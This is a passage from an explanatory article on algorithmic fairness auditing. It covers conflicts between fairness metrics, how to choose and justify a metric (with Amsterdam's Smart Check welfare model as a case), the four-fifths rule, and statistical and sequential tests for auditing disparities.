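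TPR − FPR ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_A − p_B|

The left side measures how well the tool separates people who would repay from those who would not. It is 0 for a lottery and 1 for perfect prediction. In the loan example, the base rates are 20 percentage points apart. To keep the 60-point separation that the tool now has in group A, the lender must accept gaps ε and ρ that add up to at least 12 points. It can reach that minimum with a true positive rate of 80 percent and a false positive rate of 20 percent in both groups. Equalised odds then holds exactly, and the selection rates are 50 and 38 percent. If the base rates were 50 and 45 percent, the minimum total gap for the same separation would be only 3 points.

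So a tool can come fairly close to both demographic parity and equalised odds, but closeness has a price. Suppose the lender wants every gap to be 5 points or less. The separation can then be at most 50 points, for example with these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
| True positive rate | 75% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 30% |
| Precision | 75% | 53% |

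The lender would approve 159 people who default, up from 84, and slightly fewer who repay. Many of the extra defaults would be in group B, and those borrowers might be worse off for having received the loans.

Kleinberg and colleagues also prove that a score can come very close to meeting all three of their conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. That doesn't rule out useful compromises with larger gaps. Chouldechova found that allowing even small differences in precision leaves a wide choice of error rates for COMPAS. ProPublica's counts support this. If COMPAS had the same error rates for Black and white defendants as it had for all defendants together, its precision would be about 67 percent for Black defendants and 56 percent for white defendants. The difference in precision would grow from 4 to 11 percentage points, but gaps of about 20 points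 in both error rates would disappear.

A disparity can also be larger than the theorems require. Matsui Smola and Smola tested several methods for making data fairer, using COMPAS and two income datasets. Most of the methods lost more fairness than the limit required for the predictive power they kept. An auditor who finds a large gap can therefore ask how much of it the difference in base rates makes unavoidable.

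### Are the metrics conditions of fairness?

Some philosophers question whether a fair tool has to satisfy these metrics. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), Brian Hedden imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person flips their coin once, and the task is to predict who will get heads. Using the labels to predict seems perfectly fair. Hedden then divides the people between two rooms, which stand for social groups. According to the summary in *People are not coins* (2022), the predictions violate ten of the eleven metrics Hedden considers and satisfy only calibration.

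A version with invented numbers shows how this happens. Each room has 100 people, each with a coin. In the first room, half the coins have a 90 percent chance of heads and half have a 10 percent chance. In the second, the chances are 60 and 40 percent. The predictor says "heads" for any coin above 50 percent. The expected number of heads is 50 in both rooms, so the base rates are equal. But the expected false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, because the coins in the second room are harder to predict. Nobody has treated anyone in that room unfairly. If Hedden is right, unequal error rates are at most a sign that something may be wrong, and the impossibility theorems lose much of their moral force because most of the conflicting metrics were never requirements of fairness.

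*People are not coins* objects that the example differs from most predictions about people. Each label describes that person's own coin, while a lender judges an applicant from the records of similar people, so the two kinds of prediction may have to meet different requirements. The objection is reasonable, since an applicant can complain about being judged by other people's defaults and nobody in Hedden's rooms can. The coin case may therefore not settle what lenders owe their applicants, but the objection doesn't by itself establish which metric lenders should satisfy.

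Others doubt that calibration deserves its special position. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others, and that the same is true of unequal error rates. An example where one metric is clearly required therefore doesn't justify requiring it everywhere. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) disputes the common claim that a calibrated score "means the same thing" for every group. Each person belongs to many groups at once, and a score calibrated for groups A and B may be badly wrong for the self-employed people in both.

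Group metrics can also miss complaints that involve no comparison between groups. For example, the 24 people in group B who would repay but get rejected have reason to object to the tool's mistake, even though it makes that mistake equally often in group A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* discusses both comparative and non-comparative complaints.

### Groups within groups

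Equal rates for large groups can hide unequal rates for smaller ones inside them. Suppose half the people who would repay are women in both group A and group B. These invented approvals are consistent with the original example:

| People who would repay | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 108 of 150 (72%) | 132 of 150 (88%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
| Group B | 60 of 60 (100%) | 36 of 60 (60%) | 96 of 120 (80%) |
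| Both | 168 of 210 (80%) | 168 of 210 (80%) | 336 of 420 (80%) |

A lending tool can satisfy equal opportunity between groups A and B, and between men and women, yet wrongly reject 40 percent of the women in group B who would repay and none of the men in that group who would. Researchers call combinations such as women in group B intersectional groups. Auditors can test every combination, but the number grows quickly. Two sexes, six ethnic groups and five age bands make 60 subgroups, so 1,000 applicants would leave fewer than 17 people in each on average. With so few people, many of the measured gaps would be due to chance.

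The main result of *The Pokémon Theorem* is that adding more metrics doesn't guarantee fairness either. As long as the groups' data differ in any way, a tool can pass every metric on a finite list and still fail some other comparison. Unlike the earlier theorems, this one holds even when base rates are equal. The result matters less in practice than it sounds, because the other comparison may concern something nobody would call unfair, such as how far applicants live from the coast. But it confirms that passing an audit shows fairness only on the comparisons the auditor made.

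A tool can also treat groups differently in ways that its decisions don't reveal. Popoola and Sheppard describe two loan applicants who have the same finances and both get approved. Depending on their group, the tool counts debt more heavily against one and income more heavily in favour of the other, which no metric based on approvals would detect.

### Attempts to unify the metrics

*Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (Sheng, Zhang and Diao, 2025) looks for a common form behind the metrics. Many of them calculate a rate for each group and report the largest gap between any two, which ignores the groups in between. The paper replaces the largest gap with a measure of inequality across all the groups, such as the Gini index that economists use for incomes. For the four subgroups above, with true positive rates of 60, 72, 88 and 100 percent, the largest gap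 is 40 points and the Gini index is 0.106. If the rates were 60, 60, 100 and 100 percent, the gap would still be 40 points, but the index would rise to 0.125 because the two middle groups would be further from the average.

The same approach works for more than two groups, for tools with more than two possible decisions and for predictions of quantities such as income. It gives the existing metrics a common form, but exact demographic parity and exact equalised odds still conflict because the index is zero only when all the rates are equal. A single index also doesn't identify the worst-off subgroup, so an auditor still has to publish the separate rates.

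*The AR Fairness Metamodel* (Mendez and Kampik, 2026) provides a more general language for describing fairness. It describes any situation by its agents, the resources they can receive, and relevant attributes such as need. A fairness measure assigns each distribution of resources a number from 0 to 1. The paper's main example is Australia's child care subsidy. Dividing the budget for late 2024 equally among families gives each about 1,275 Australian dollars a month, while dividing it equally among children gives 896 dollars per child. A family with three children would get more than twice as much under the second rule. Both rules are forms of equality, and writing them in the same notation makes it obvious that one counts families and the other counts children.

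*A Unifying Human-Centered AI Fairness Framework* (2025) expresses eight metrics as ratios and lets stakeholders weight each one. For the loan tool, the ratio between the groups is 0.60 for demographic parity and 1.00 for equal opportunity. An equally weighted average would be 0.80, but giving equal opportunity three quarters of the weight would raise it to 0.90. Because the weights change the result, the people who set them need to explain why one kind of equality matters more than another for this use.

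## Choosing and justifying a fairness metric

When fairness metrics conflict, an auditor has to decide which one matters most for the case, even if the audit reports all of them. The loan tool for groups A and B passed equal opportunity but failed equalised odds, so the auditor must decide whether that failure counts against it. *Measuring the right thing* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2025) describes what a good argument for one metric must contain.

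### From a value to a metric in two steps

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp distinguish a concept, such as fairness, from its conceptions, which are more specific ways to understand it. The auditor's first step is to choose a conception, which starts with asking what the concept is good for. The answer may differ from how people use the concept, since a society can use the word "justice" to defend harsher punishment for a minority. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest that the point of fairness is to guide how people treat each other and so promote harmony and trust. The auditor then has to show that the chosen conception serves this purpose better than its rivals in the setting at hand.

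In the second step, the auditor turns the conception of fairness into a metric. The auditor identifies what matters morally under that conception, breaks it down into measurable elements, and justifies each one for this use. If the metric combines several elements, the auditor must also justify their weights.

Insurance shows how the right metric depends on the conception of fairness chosen in the first step. Suppose young drivers cost an insurer 600 euros a year on average and older drivers 400, and there are equally many of each. Under chance solidarity, people with similar risks should share the cost of bad luck. Young drivers then pay 600 euros and older drivers 400, and the matching metric checks that people who pay the same premium have the same expected damages. Under risk solidarity, everyone should share the risks themselves, as in many health insurance schemes. Everyone then pays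 500 euros, which is fair under this conception but fails the first metric because young drivers have higher expected damages.

### The argument applied to loans

For a bank's loan tool, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp start from the philosopher John Rawls's view that economic inequalities must benefit the least advantaged most. The metric should therefore track the tool's effect on the finances of the worst-off group. They cite simulations by Liu and colleagues in which equalising approval rates gave disadvantaged groups many loans they couldn't afford, and the harm from defaults often outweighed the benefit of the extra credit. They conclude that the most harmful mistake for applicants is a false positive, a loan that the borrower fails to repay, so the bank should compare false positive rates between groups.

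The argument has two weaknesses. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp admit that they adopt Rawls's conception largely because it is influential. Their metric also checks whether two groups have equal rates, whereas Rawls cared about how well off the worst-off group is. In the loan example, the false positive rate is 8.6 percent in group B and 20 percent in group A. If group B is the poorer one, the lender could equalise the rates by giving unaffordable loans to 32 more people in that group, which would hardly help them. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp expect that equal rates will usually also give the worst-off group the best outcome, and they recommend pursuing that outcome directly when equal rates don't. An auditor who accepts their argument should therefore report the number of harmful loans in each group as well as the gap in false positive rates.

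They also warn that one metric will rarely be enough. A lottery for jobs satisfies demographic parity, but most people would call it unfair because it ignores merit. They expect that choosing between conceptions of fairness will remain difficult in practice, so as a fallback they propose that assessors publish which conception they adopted and why.

### Decision trees

A decision tree replaces this open-ended argument with a series of questions that lead to a metric. *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), from the City of Amsterdam, recommends the University of Chicago's Aequitas fairness tree to the city's developers. The first question is whether fairness concerns who gets selected or who suffers from errors. If it concerns selection, the tree leads to demographic parity or to equal numbers from each group. If it concerns errors, the next question is whether the labels in the data, such as "fraud"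 and "no fraud", are trustworthy. If they aren't, the tree leads to counterfactual fairness. If they are, the user says whether the intervention is punitive or assistive, because a punitive system mainly harms people it wrongly selects and an assistive one mainly harms people it wrongly leaves out. The last question is whose chances of suffering an error matter most.

The City of Amsterdam used the tree for a model that helps officials decide which reports of illegal holiday rentals to investigate first. The city chose to compare error rates rather than selection rates because residents should bear the burden of an investigation only when necessary. It generally trusted the labels, classed investigations as punitive, and was most concerned about residents who had done nothing wrong. These answers lead to equal false positive rates as the fairness metric.

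Smart Check, a model the city built to flag welfare applications for investigation, was also punitive in this sense, but the city chose a different metric for it, the number of wrongly flagged people in a group divided by the size of the group. The newsroom Lighthouse Reports published results for the model's first version that show how much the last question matters.

| Whose chances matter most | Metric | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
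|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group | Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| People the model flags | Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 33.3% | 39.6% |
| People who needed no investigation | Wrongly flagged, as a share of these people (false positive rate) | 43.9% | 25.9% |

Non-Dutch applicants did about 30 percent worse than Dutch applicants on the city's metric and 70 percent worse on the false positive rate, the metric used for holiday rentals. On the third metric, Dutch applicants did worse. The city's metric shows a smaller gap than the false positive rate because, according to the labels, only about 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants needed no investigation, compared with 53 percent of Dutch applicants. If the model had wrongly flagged 13.7 percent of all applicants in each group, the city's metric would have shown no gap. But among applicants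 who needed no investigation, the chance of being flagged would still have been 34 percent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 percent for Dutch applicants.

Hertweck and Heitz (2021) argue that this choice of a part of the population determines which theory of fairness a metric expresses. Anyone using the tree has to make that choice themselves, and answering the earlier questions also involves moral judgements. Smart Check's labels came from past investigations, and the city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation, so another team might have answered that the labels weren't trustworthy and ended up with counterfactual fairness.

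A loan is also hard to classify. Most people would call it assistive, which suggests comparing wrongful rejections. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp treat an unaffordable loan as the greater harm, which puts it on the punitive side of the tree. The tool for groups A and B wrongly rejects 20 percent of good applicants in each group, so it passes if the loan is classed as assistive but fails if it is classed as punitive.

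*Towards the Right Kind of Fairness in AI* (Ruf and Detyniecki, 2021) presents a similar instrument, the Fairness Compass, developed at the insurer AXA. It covers only group metrics, and its users document the reasoning behind their choice. The paper's running example is a fraud detection tool that wrongly flags 21 percent of men's legitimate insurance claims and 43 percent of women's, although a third of the claims from each sex are fraudulent. Because the base rates are equal, the insurer can't attribute this gap to a conflict between metrics. The Compass's questions are easy to follow, but answering them can be as hard as the original problem, so the Compass doesn't always make finding the right definition as "simple" and "straightforward" as Ruf and Detyniecki say. Its main benefit is probably the documented reasoning, which lets an outsider see which answer led to the metric and dispute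 it.

### Why EU law doesn't supply a formula

Some laws prescribe a metric, but EU discrimination law doesn't. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, argue that legislators deliberately wrote the rules in general terms so that courts could adapt them to each country and case. Judges decide which groups to compare, how serious the harm is, what evidence to admit and whether the defendant has a good justification. Their decisions depend partly on local history, for instance whether a disparity continues a long-standing injustice. A fixed formula would leave out that history, and developers who chose their own formula would take over decisions that belong to the courts.

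Wachter and colleagues still want more statistics in court. A worker may notice a manager's prejudice, but a rejected applicant can't see how a tool treated everyone else, so the intuition judges have often relied on is less useful. When European courts have used numbers, they have often asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people at a disadvantage. This works badly for minorities. If a company has 100 white and 10 black employees, a rule that harms all 10 black employees and 10 of the white ones would pass this test, because black employees are only half of those harmed.

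### Conditional demographic disparity

Wachter and colleagues propose a different statistic for courts, conditional demographic disparity. Demographic disparity exists when a protected group makes up a larger share of the people who lose out (D) than of those who benefit (A). The conditional version makes the same comparison among people who share some attribute R, such as an income band:

D_R > A_R

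The lender approved 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. To illustrate, we use an invented split of these applicants into two income bands.

| Applicants | Approved men | Approved women | Rejected men | Rejected women | Women among approved (A) | Women among rejected (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher income | 350 | 210 | 150 | 90 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Lower income | 150 | 210 | 350 | 490 | 58.3% | 58.3% |
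| All | 500 | 420 | 500 | 580 | 45.7% | 53.7% |

Overall, women's share of rejected applicants is 8 percentage points higher than their share of approved applicants. Within each income band, the two shares are equal. The lender treats men and women with similar incomes alike, and the overall gap arises because a larger proportion of the women than of the men have low incomes.

Wachter and colleagues illustrate the measure with graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in the 1970s. In the data they use, women made up 32 percent of admitted applicants and 46 percent of rejected ones. But women applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. When each department's shares are averaged, weighted by its number of applicants, women made up 42 percent of the admitted and 40 percent of the rejected.

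The most serious objection concerns the choice of R, the attributes to condition on. If women earn less partly because of discrimination, conditioning on income hides an injustice that the lender passes on. But if income is a legitimate reason to refuse a loan, leaving it out means blaming the lender for inequality elsewhere. Auditors can't use the formula to decide which view is right, and Wachter and colleagues leave the decision to the courts. A company that could pick R itself could easily explain a disparity away. Testing every possible attribute wouldn't solve the problem, because some groups would show a disparity by chance.

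Averages can also hide differences. Nearly all of the 2-point advantage for women at Berkeley comes from one department, which admitted 82 percent of its few female applicants and 62 percent of the men. Two other departments admitted women at a lower rate than men.

The gap between D and A also depends on the group's size. If a tool approves 20 percent of one group and 50 percent of everyone else, the gap is 33 points when the group makes up half of the applicants, but only about 1 point when it makes up 1 percent. A judge who looked only at the gap could overlook severe treatment of a small minority, which is the problem Wachter and colleagues found in the older test. Publishing approval rates next to the shares would prevent this.

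They present the measure as a way to warn developers and give both sides in court the same evidence, not as a verdict. Eindhoven University of Technology's report *Onderzoeksrapport Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) finds that lawyers and data scientists are often still unsure how far quantitative methods overlap with the legal test for discrimination.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam applied a carefully chosen fairness metric to Smart Check, a model it began designing in 2019 to replace the caseworkers who decide which welfare applications to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. It trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, using 15 characteristics, such as assets and earlier benefits, but not gender or nationality.

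Amsterdam chose its metric to spread the burden of wrongful welfare investigations evenly across groups, since investigators can demand bank statements and visit people's homes. It rejected another metric, the share of flagged people who were flagged wrongly, because it thought this focused too narrowly on the model's efficiency. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Lighthouse Reports and Pulitzer Center, 2025) reports who was more likely to be wrongly flagged at each stage.

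| Stage | By nationality | By sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch | Women |
| First model, tested without consequences for applicants | Non-Dutch, by about 30% | Men, by 14% |
| Model after reweighting | Roughly equal | Men |
| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch | Women, by 22% |

The first model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. To correct this, the city reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to the others, and it did the reverse among cases that had not. This weakened the association in the training data between errors and characteristics common among non-Western applicants.

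The gap on the city's metric almost disappeared, but the gap in the share of errors among flagged people grew. The first model had already wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and this disparity also grew. The city had not checked for this. A model with large gaps may have room to improve on several metrics together, so the impossibility theorems don't support Lighthouse Reports' statement that reducing bias on one definition will always increase it on another.

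In the pilot, the model processed nearly 1,600 real applications. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, and nobody has established why, though chance may have contributed. In a hypothetical case where the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women, the women's rate would be about 22 percent higher, but the difference could well be due to chance.

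The project manager said the city could not "definitely" say that the model didn't discriminate. The team wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said that such a biased algorithm would have been very difficult to justify. The city went back to its caseworkers, whose errors also fell more heavily on women and Dutch nationals. Because the model had replaced the caseworkers during the pilot, the city couldn't compare the two on the same applications. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, last changed in September 2025, lists the model as out of use but still includes the claim that it treats groups more equally than current practice on almost all sensitive characteristics.

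Smart Check failed the test the city had set for it, so it is unclear whether a different metric would have prevented the failure. Choosing the metric in advance still helped, because the city could not easily switch to a more favorable definition after seeing the results.

### Who should choose the metric

Experts can work out what each metric implies and notice when a choice contradicts its stated reasons. But Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that appealing to expert judgement leaves the problem unsolved, since the experts need reasons too. Amsterdam's specialists chose different metrics for two kinds of investigation, and both choices were defensible. Experts also make technical mistakes. The instructions for calculating demographic parity in Amsterdam's handbook use the name "Positive Predictive Value", which usually means precision, but give the formula for the selection rate, so a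 developer who relied on the name would calculate precision instead.

Courts have more authority to settle a moral dispute, but they usually rule after the harm has occurred. Hilde Weerts, a fairness researcher interviewed in Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, says discrimination can really only be established once it has happened. An auditor who has to approve a tool before launch can use the law to rule out some choices, but will often have several left.

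The people affected know best how a mistake harms them, but studies of their preferences don't agree on a metric. Amsterdam's handbook, citing work by Srivastava and colleagues from 2019, says that demographic parity comes closest to how people perceive fairness. Yet the lay participants in the first credit study by Luo and colleagues never chose equal approval rates. People's preferences may depend on the decision at stake and on how researchers explain the options, so an auditor shouldn't use a preference found in one setting to justify a metric in another.

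Affected people may also reject the question of which metric to use. Amsterdam presented Smart Check to its Participation Council, a 15-member body that includes benefit recipients and their advocates. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) credits the council with valuable input, and the city dropped age and other variables because of its comments. But in March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment, arguing that it affected fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city went ahead with the pilot a year later. The council objected to using the model at all, and none of the metrics in the Aequitas tree could have captured that objection.

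## Setting a pass mark and testing against it

To reach a verdict, an auditor needs a metric, a pass mark and a rule for how much evidence is enough. The auditor must judge whether a gap is too large and whether it is real, since chance may have produced part of it, as in Amsterdam's pilot.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known pass mark comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The EEOC (1978), the US agency that enforces employment discrimination law, adopted them jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. If the selection rate for a race, sex or ethnic group is less than four-fifths of the rate for the most selected group (an impact ratio below 0.80), the agencies will generally regard this "as evidence of adverse impact". Above that ratio, they generally will not.

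People who quote the rule often leave out the exceptions in the same paragraph. A smaller difference may count if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer discouraged members of the group from applying. A larger one may not count if it rests on small numbers and is not statistically significant. When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

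Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace the rule to guidance that California issued in 1972 and find no official justification for the 80 percent figure. According to an anecdotal account of the drafting, one camp wanted 70 percent and another wanted 90, so they settled on 80. The drafters would have liked to start with a statistical test, but the state's enforcement staff could not realistically run one. Federal investigators also needed a quick way to choose cases, since the EEOC's caseload was estimated at up to 80,000 investigations a year. In questions and answers on the guidelines, the agencies called the figure a rule of thumb that "is not intended as a legal definition".

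Fairness software nevertheless offers the ratio as a "disparate impact" metric, named after the US legal doctrine on neutral-looking practices that disproportionately harm a protected group. Watkins and Chen object that a court must also decide which population to compare, which statistical test suits the facts, and whether the practice caused the disparity. The defendant can then argue that the practice is a business necessity. Courts give significance tests more weight than the four-fifths rule, and one federal court decided that satisfying the rule was not a sufficient defence. The US fair lending regulations don't mention the rule in this context, so a lender with a ratio of 0.84 gets no legal protection from it.

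The software metric also differs from the original rule by comparing a protected group with the majority rather than with whichever group has the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 50 percent of the majority, 70 percent of one minority and 45 percent of another. The second minority's ratio is 0.90 under the software's definition but 0.64 under the original rule.

The rule is losing its official standing at the EEOC. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the commission voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to withdraw the selection standards. The National Law Review had earlier reported a projected effective date of January 2027 and an EEOC statement that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines. Audits will probably keep using the 0.80 figure anyway, because so many software tools use it.

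### Why a ratio alone is not evidence

An impact ratio doesn't reveal how many people it is based on. In the example with groups A and B, the lender approved 50 and 30 percent, a ratio of 0.60. Those rates could come from a thousand applicants or from fifty. A two-proportion test takes the number into account:

z = (p_A − p_B) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n_A + 1/n_B))

Here p_A and p_B are the two selection rates, p is the rate for both groups combined (0.42), and n_A and n_B are the numbers of applicants in each group. The bottom of the fraction is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. By convention, auditors call a gap statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, which happens about 5 percent of the time when the true rates are equal.

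| Applicants in A and B | Approved | Impact ratio | z | Probability of a gap this large if the true rates are equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | 300 and 120 | 0.60 | 6.3 | Less than one in a billion |
| 60 and 40 | 30 and 12 | 0.60 | 2.0 | 4.7% |
| 30 and 20 | 15 and 6 | 0.60 | 1.4 | 16% |

Chance is quite a believable explanation for the gap with fifty applicants, but not with a thousand. The middle row is so close to the significance threshold that approving one more person from group B would lower z to 1.7. Fisher's exact test, which counts the possible outcomes instead of using an approximation, gives 6.3 percent for the same hundred people, so the gap is no longer significant. Watkins and Chen note that when valid tests disagree like this, the court has to decide between them on the facts of the case.

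Large samples create the opposite problem. The lender's approval rates of 50 percent for 1,000 men and 42 percent for 1,000 women give a ratio of 0.84, which passes the four-fifths rule, but z is 3.6, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap. If there were 100,000 applicants of each sex and the rates were 50.0 and 49.4 percent, z would be 2.7, even though few people would care about the difference. A significance test shows only that a gap probably exists, so somebody still has to decide how large a gap is acceptable.

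The ratio also depends on which outcome is measured. If a tool approves 98 percent of one group and 90 percent of another, the ratio of approval rates is 0.92, which passes easily, but the second group is five times as likely to be rejected. Approval rates of 2.0 and 1.5 percent differ by only half a percentage point, but their ratio is 0.75, which fails.

### False alarms and missed unfairness

An auditor can fail a tool that treats the groups equally (a false alarm) or pass one that does not (missed unfairness). The next table compares how often each mistake happens under the four-fifths rule and the two-proportion test. The "equal" tool has a true selection rate of 40 percent in both groups, and the "unequal" tool has true rates of 50 and 30 percent. Most figures are rounded to the nearest 5 percent.

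| Applicants in A and B | Equal tool fails the rule | Equal tool fails the test | Unequal tool fails the rule | Unequal tool fails the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 and 400 | Under 1% | 5% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 60 and 40 | 35% | 5% | 85% | 50% |
| 30 and 20 | 50% | 5% | 75% | 30% |

With fifty applicants, an auditor who relies on the ratio would fail half of the tools that treat both groups equally, and one who relies on the test would miss 70 percent of the tools that treat them unequally. Reducing both errors together requires more data, because fifty decisions don't contain enough information for any pass mark to do it.

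A non-significant result from a small sample should not count as a pass. The two-proportion test assumes that the rates are equal unless the data contradict this, which favours companies with few applicants or poor records. An auditor who wants positive evidence of fairness has to set the largest acceptable gap first, and then require data that rule out anything larger instead.

### Testing many groups

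The probability of a false alarm rises with the number of comparisons. If an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level on a tool with no real gaps, the probability of at least one significant result is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. With 60 tests, one for each combination of sex, ethnicity and age band, it is 95 percent.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 percent by the number of tests. With 60 tests, a result is significant only if chance would produce one that extreme no more than 0.08 percent of the time, which means a z of at least about 3.3. The gap between the lender's men and women, with a z of 3.6, would still be significant. A z of 2.0 would not be, so the auditor would miss more real disparities, mostly in the smallest subgroups. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (Jafta, Fabris-Rotelli and colleagues, 2026) points to a more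 refined method by Cherian and Candès, which repeatedly resamples the data to set limits on the disparities of a whole collection of groups at once.

The four-fifths rule has no such correction, and it compares every group with the most selected one, whose rate may be highest by chance. Suppose six ethnic groups have 50 applicants each and the same true selection rate of 40 percent. On average, the highest measured rate would be about 49 percent and the lowest about 31. Their ratio is 0.64, so a tool with no real disparity would usually fail. An auditor can reduce the problem by listing the comparisons that matter before seeing the data and treating any others as leads to check on new applicants.

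### Stopping once the evidence is strong enough

External auditors often pay for evidence one query at a time, so they want to stop as soon as the answer is clear. But stopping early with an ordinary test produces too many false positives. An auditor who tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first z-score beyond ±1.96 will wrongly flag about 19 percent of tools that have no gap, instead of the intended 5 percent.

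Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, propose a test designed for repeated checking. It has a tolerance, set at 5 percentage points in their experiments. After each query, the auditor finds the pair of selection rates that best fits the data among all pairs more than 5 points apart, then does the same among pairs within 5 points. The statistic is:

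Λ = log(likelihood of the data under the best violating pair / likelihood under the best compliant pair)

The auditor fails the tool when Λ reaches 2.77, which means the data are 16 times as likely under the violating pair as under the compliant pair. The auditor passes it when Λ falls to −1.56, which means the data are almost five times as likely under the compliant pair. While Λ is between these limits, the auditor sends another query. If the auditor reaches 4,000 queries or runs out of cases first, the audit is inconclusive.

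Suppose an auditor has seen 100 people from each of two groups, and the tool selected 50 percent of one and 30 percent of the other. Λ is then about 2.4, so the audit continues. If the rates stay the same, Λ exceeds 2.77 before the auditor has seen 120 people from each group, and the tool fails.

Pitsiorlas and colleagues tried this on models that predict whether people in two US datasets, Adult and ACS, earn more than $50,000, with men and women as the groups. They ran each audit 20 times with the cases in a different order. These are the results for one type of model when the auditor could see only its decisions:

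| Dataset and metric | Actual gap, in points | Average queries | Correct verdicts, sequential | Correct verdicts, fixed sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 | 191 | 100% | 100% |
| ACS, demographic parity | 9.2 | 2,349 | 75% | 100% |
| ACS, equal opportunity | 2.0 | 2,711 | 70% | 95% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 | 2,751 | 20% | 100% |

The fixed sample used 4,000 queries, or 3,362 in the last row. Where the gap was far above the tolerance, the sequential audit reached the same verdict with about a twentieth of the queries. Where the gap was near the tolerance, it mostly reached no verdict. All the sequential failures in the table were inconclusive audits, which the researchers counted as incorrect. The sequential audit reached wrong verdicts for only one model, which is not in the table, in 2 of 20 runs.

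Results near the tolerance stay unclear because the number of queries needed grows with the inverse square of the distance from it. With a tolerance of 5 points, a gap of 20 points is 15 over, while a gap of 7.5 points is only 2.5 over. The smaller gap is a sixth as far from the tolerance, so it takes about 36 times as many queries. In the earlier example, that would be about 4,200 people from each group, more than twice the whole budget.

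The comparison in the last row unfairly favours the fixed sample. Its 3,362 people were everyone available for that test, and the researchers defined the correct verdict by the gap among those same people, so the fixed sample's result was bound to match it. They also don't guarantee particular error rates for their stopping limits, which they adapted from a classic test between two exact hypotheses.

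Access to the model's raw scores, not just its decisions, sometimes reduced the number of queries an audit needed. In the ACS audit of demographic parity, the average fell from 2,349 queries to 708. But the score-based audit tests for a gap in average scores rather than selection rates, so it gives only indirect evidence about the metric in the rule. For equal opportunity on the same dataset, score-based audits were mostly inconclusive, even though the models complied.

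Anyone who adopts such a test therefore has to decide in advance what happens after an inconclusive audit. A regulator could require the company to supply more cases, or treat the result as a failure to demonstrate compliance. Counting an inconclusive result as a pass would reward companies for limiting auditors' access.

### Why a threshold may not transfer to another population

Even with plenty of data, a pass mark that works in one place can fail in another. Jafta and colleagues argue this for decisions about people spread across a city, such as loans or insurance. Their score compares pairs of people with similar merit, meaning the features that legitimately bear on the decision, after removing the part of those features that location explains:

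T = Σ w |π₁ − π₂| Δ / Σ w

In each pair, π₁ and π₂ are the shares of protected-group members living around the two people, and w is larger when their merit is more similar. Δ is 1 if the person in the area with the larger share gets the bad outcome and the other does not, and 0 otherwise.

Even a fair system scores above zero. Suppose two equally deserving people each have a 40 percent chance of rejection, and the shares in their areas differ by 0.2. In 0.4 × 0.6 = 24 percent of cases, only the person in the area with the larger share will be rejected, which adds 0.2 × 0.24 = 0.048 to the score on average. A fair system's overall score depends on who lives where.

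The proposed protocol has six steps. First, the regulator, with experts and affected people, declares which features make two people comparable. Second, it declares a "fair world", a model of how outcomes would look under a fair system, including how much they may legitimately vary between areas. The regulator makes both declarations before anyone examines the outcomes. Third, the auditor estimates the protected group's geography and the effect of location on merit, without using the outcomes. Fourth, the auditor calculates a range of plausible scores and uses the low end. Fifth, the auditor redraws everyone's outcomes 499 times from the fair world fitted to that city, and flags the system only if its score is higher than about 95 percent of the scores from the redrawn outcomes. Sixth, the auditor reports the verdict along with the declarations behind it.

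Since nobody knows for certain whether a real system is fair, Jafta and colleagues simulated cities of 800 residents in which they had decided this themselves. In the harder simulations, outcomes also clustered by area for reasons unrelated to merit or the protected group. They used about 500 cities or more for each of these rates:

| What the auditor used | Fair cities flagged | Unfair cities flagged |
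|---|---|---|
| *Merit and geography known exactly* | | |
| Fair world without legitimate clustering (step 2 left out) | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| True fair world, which no real auditor would know | 5.3% | 73.4% |
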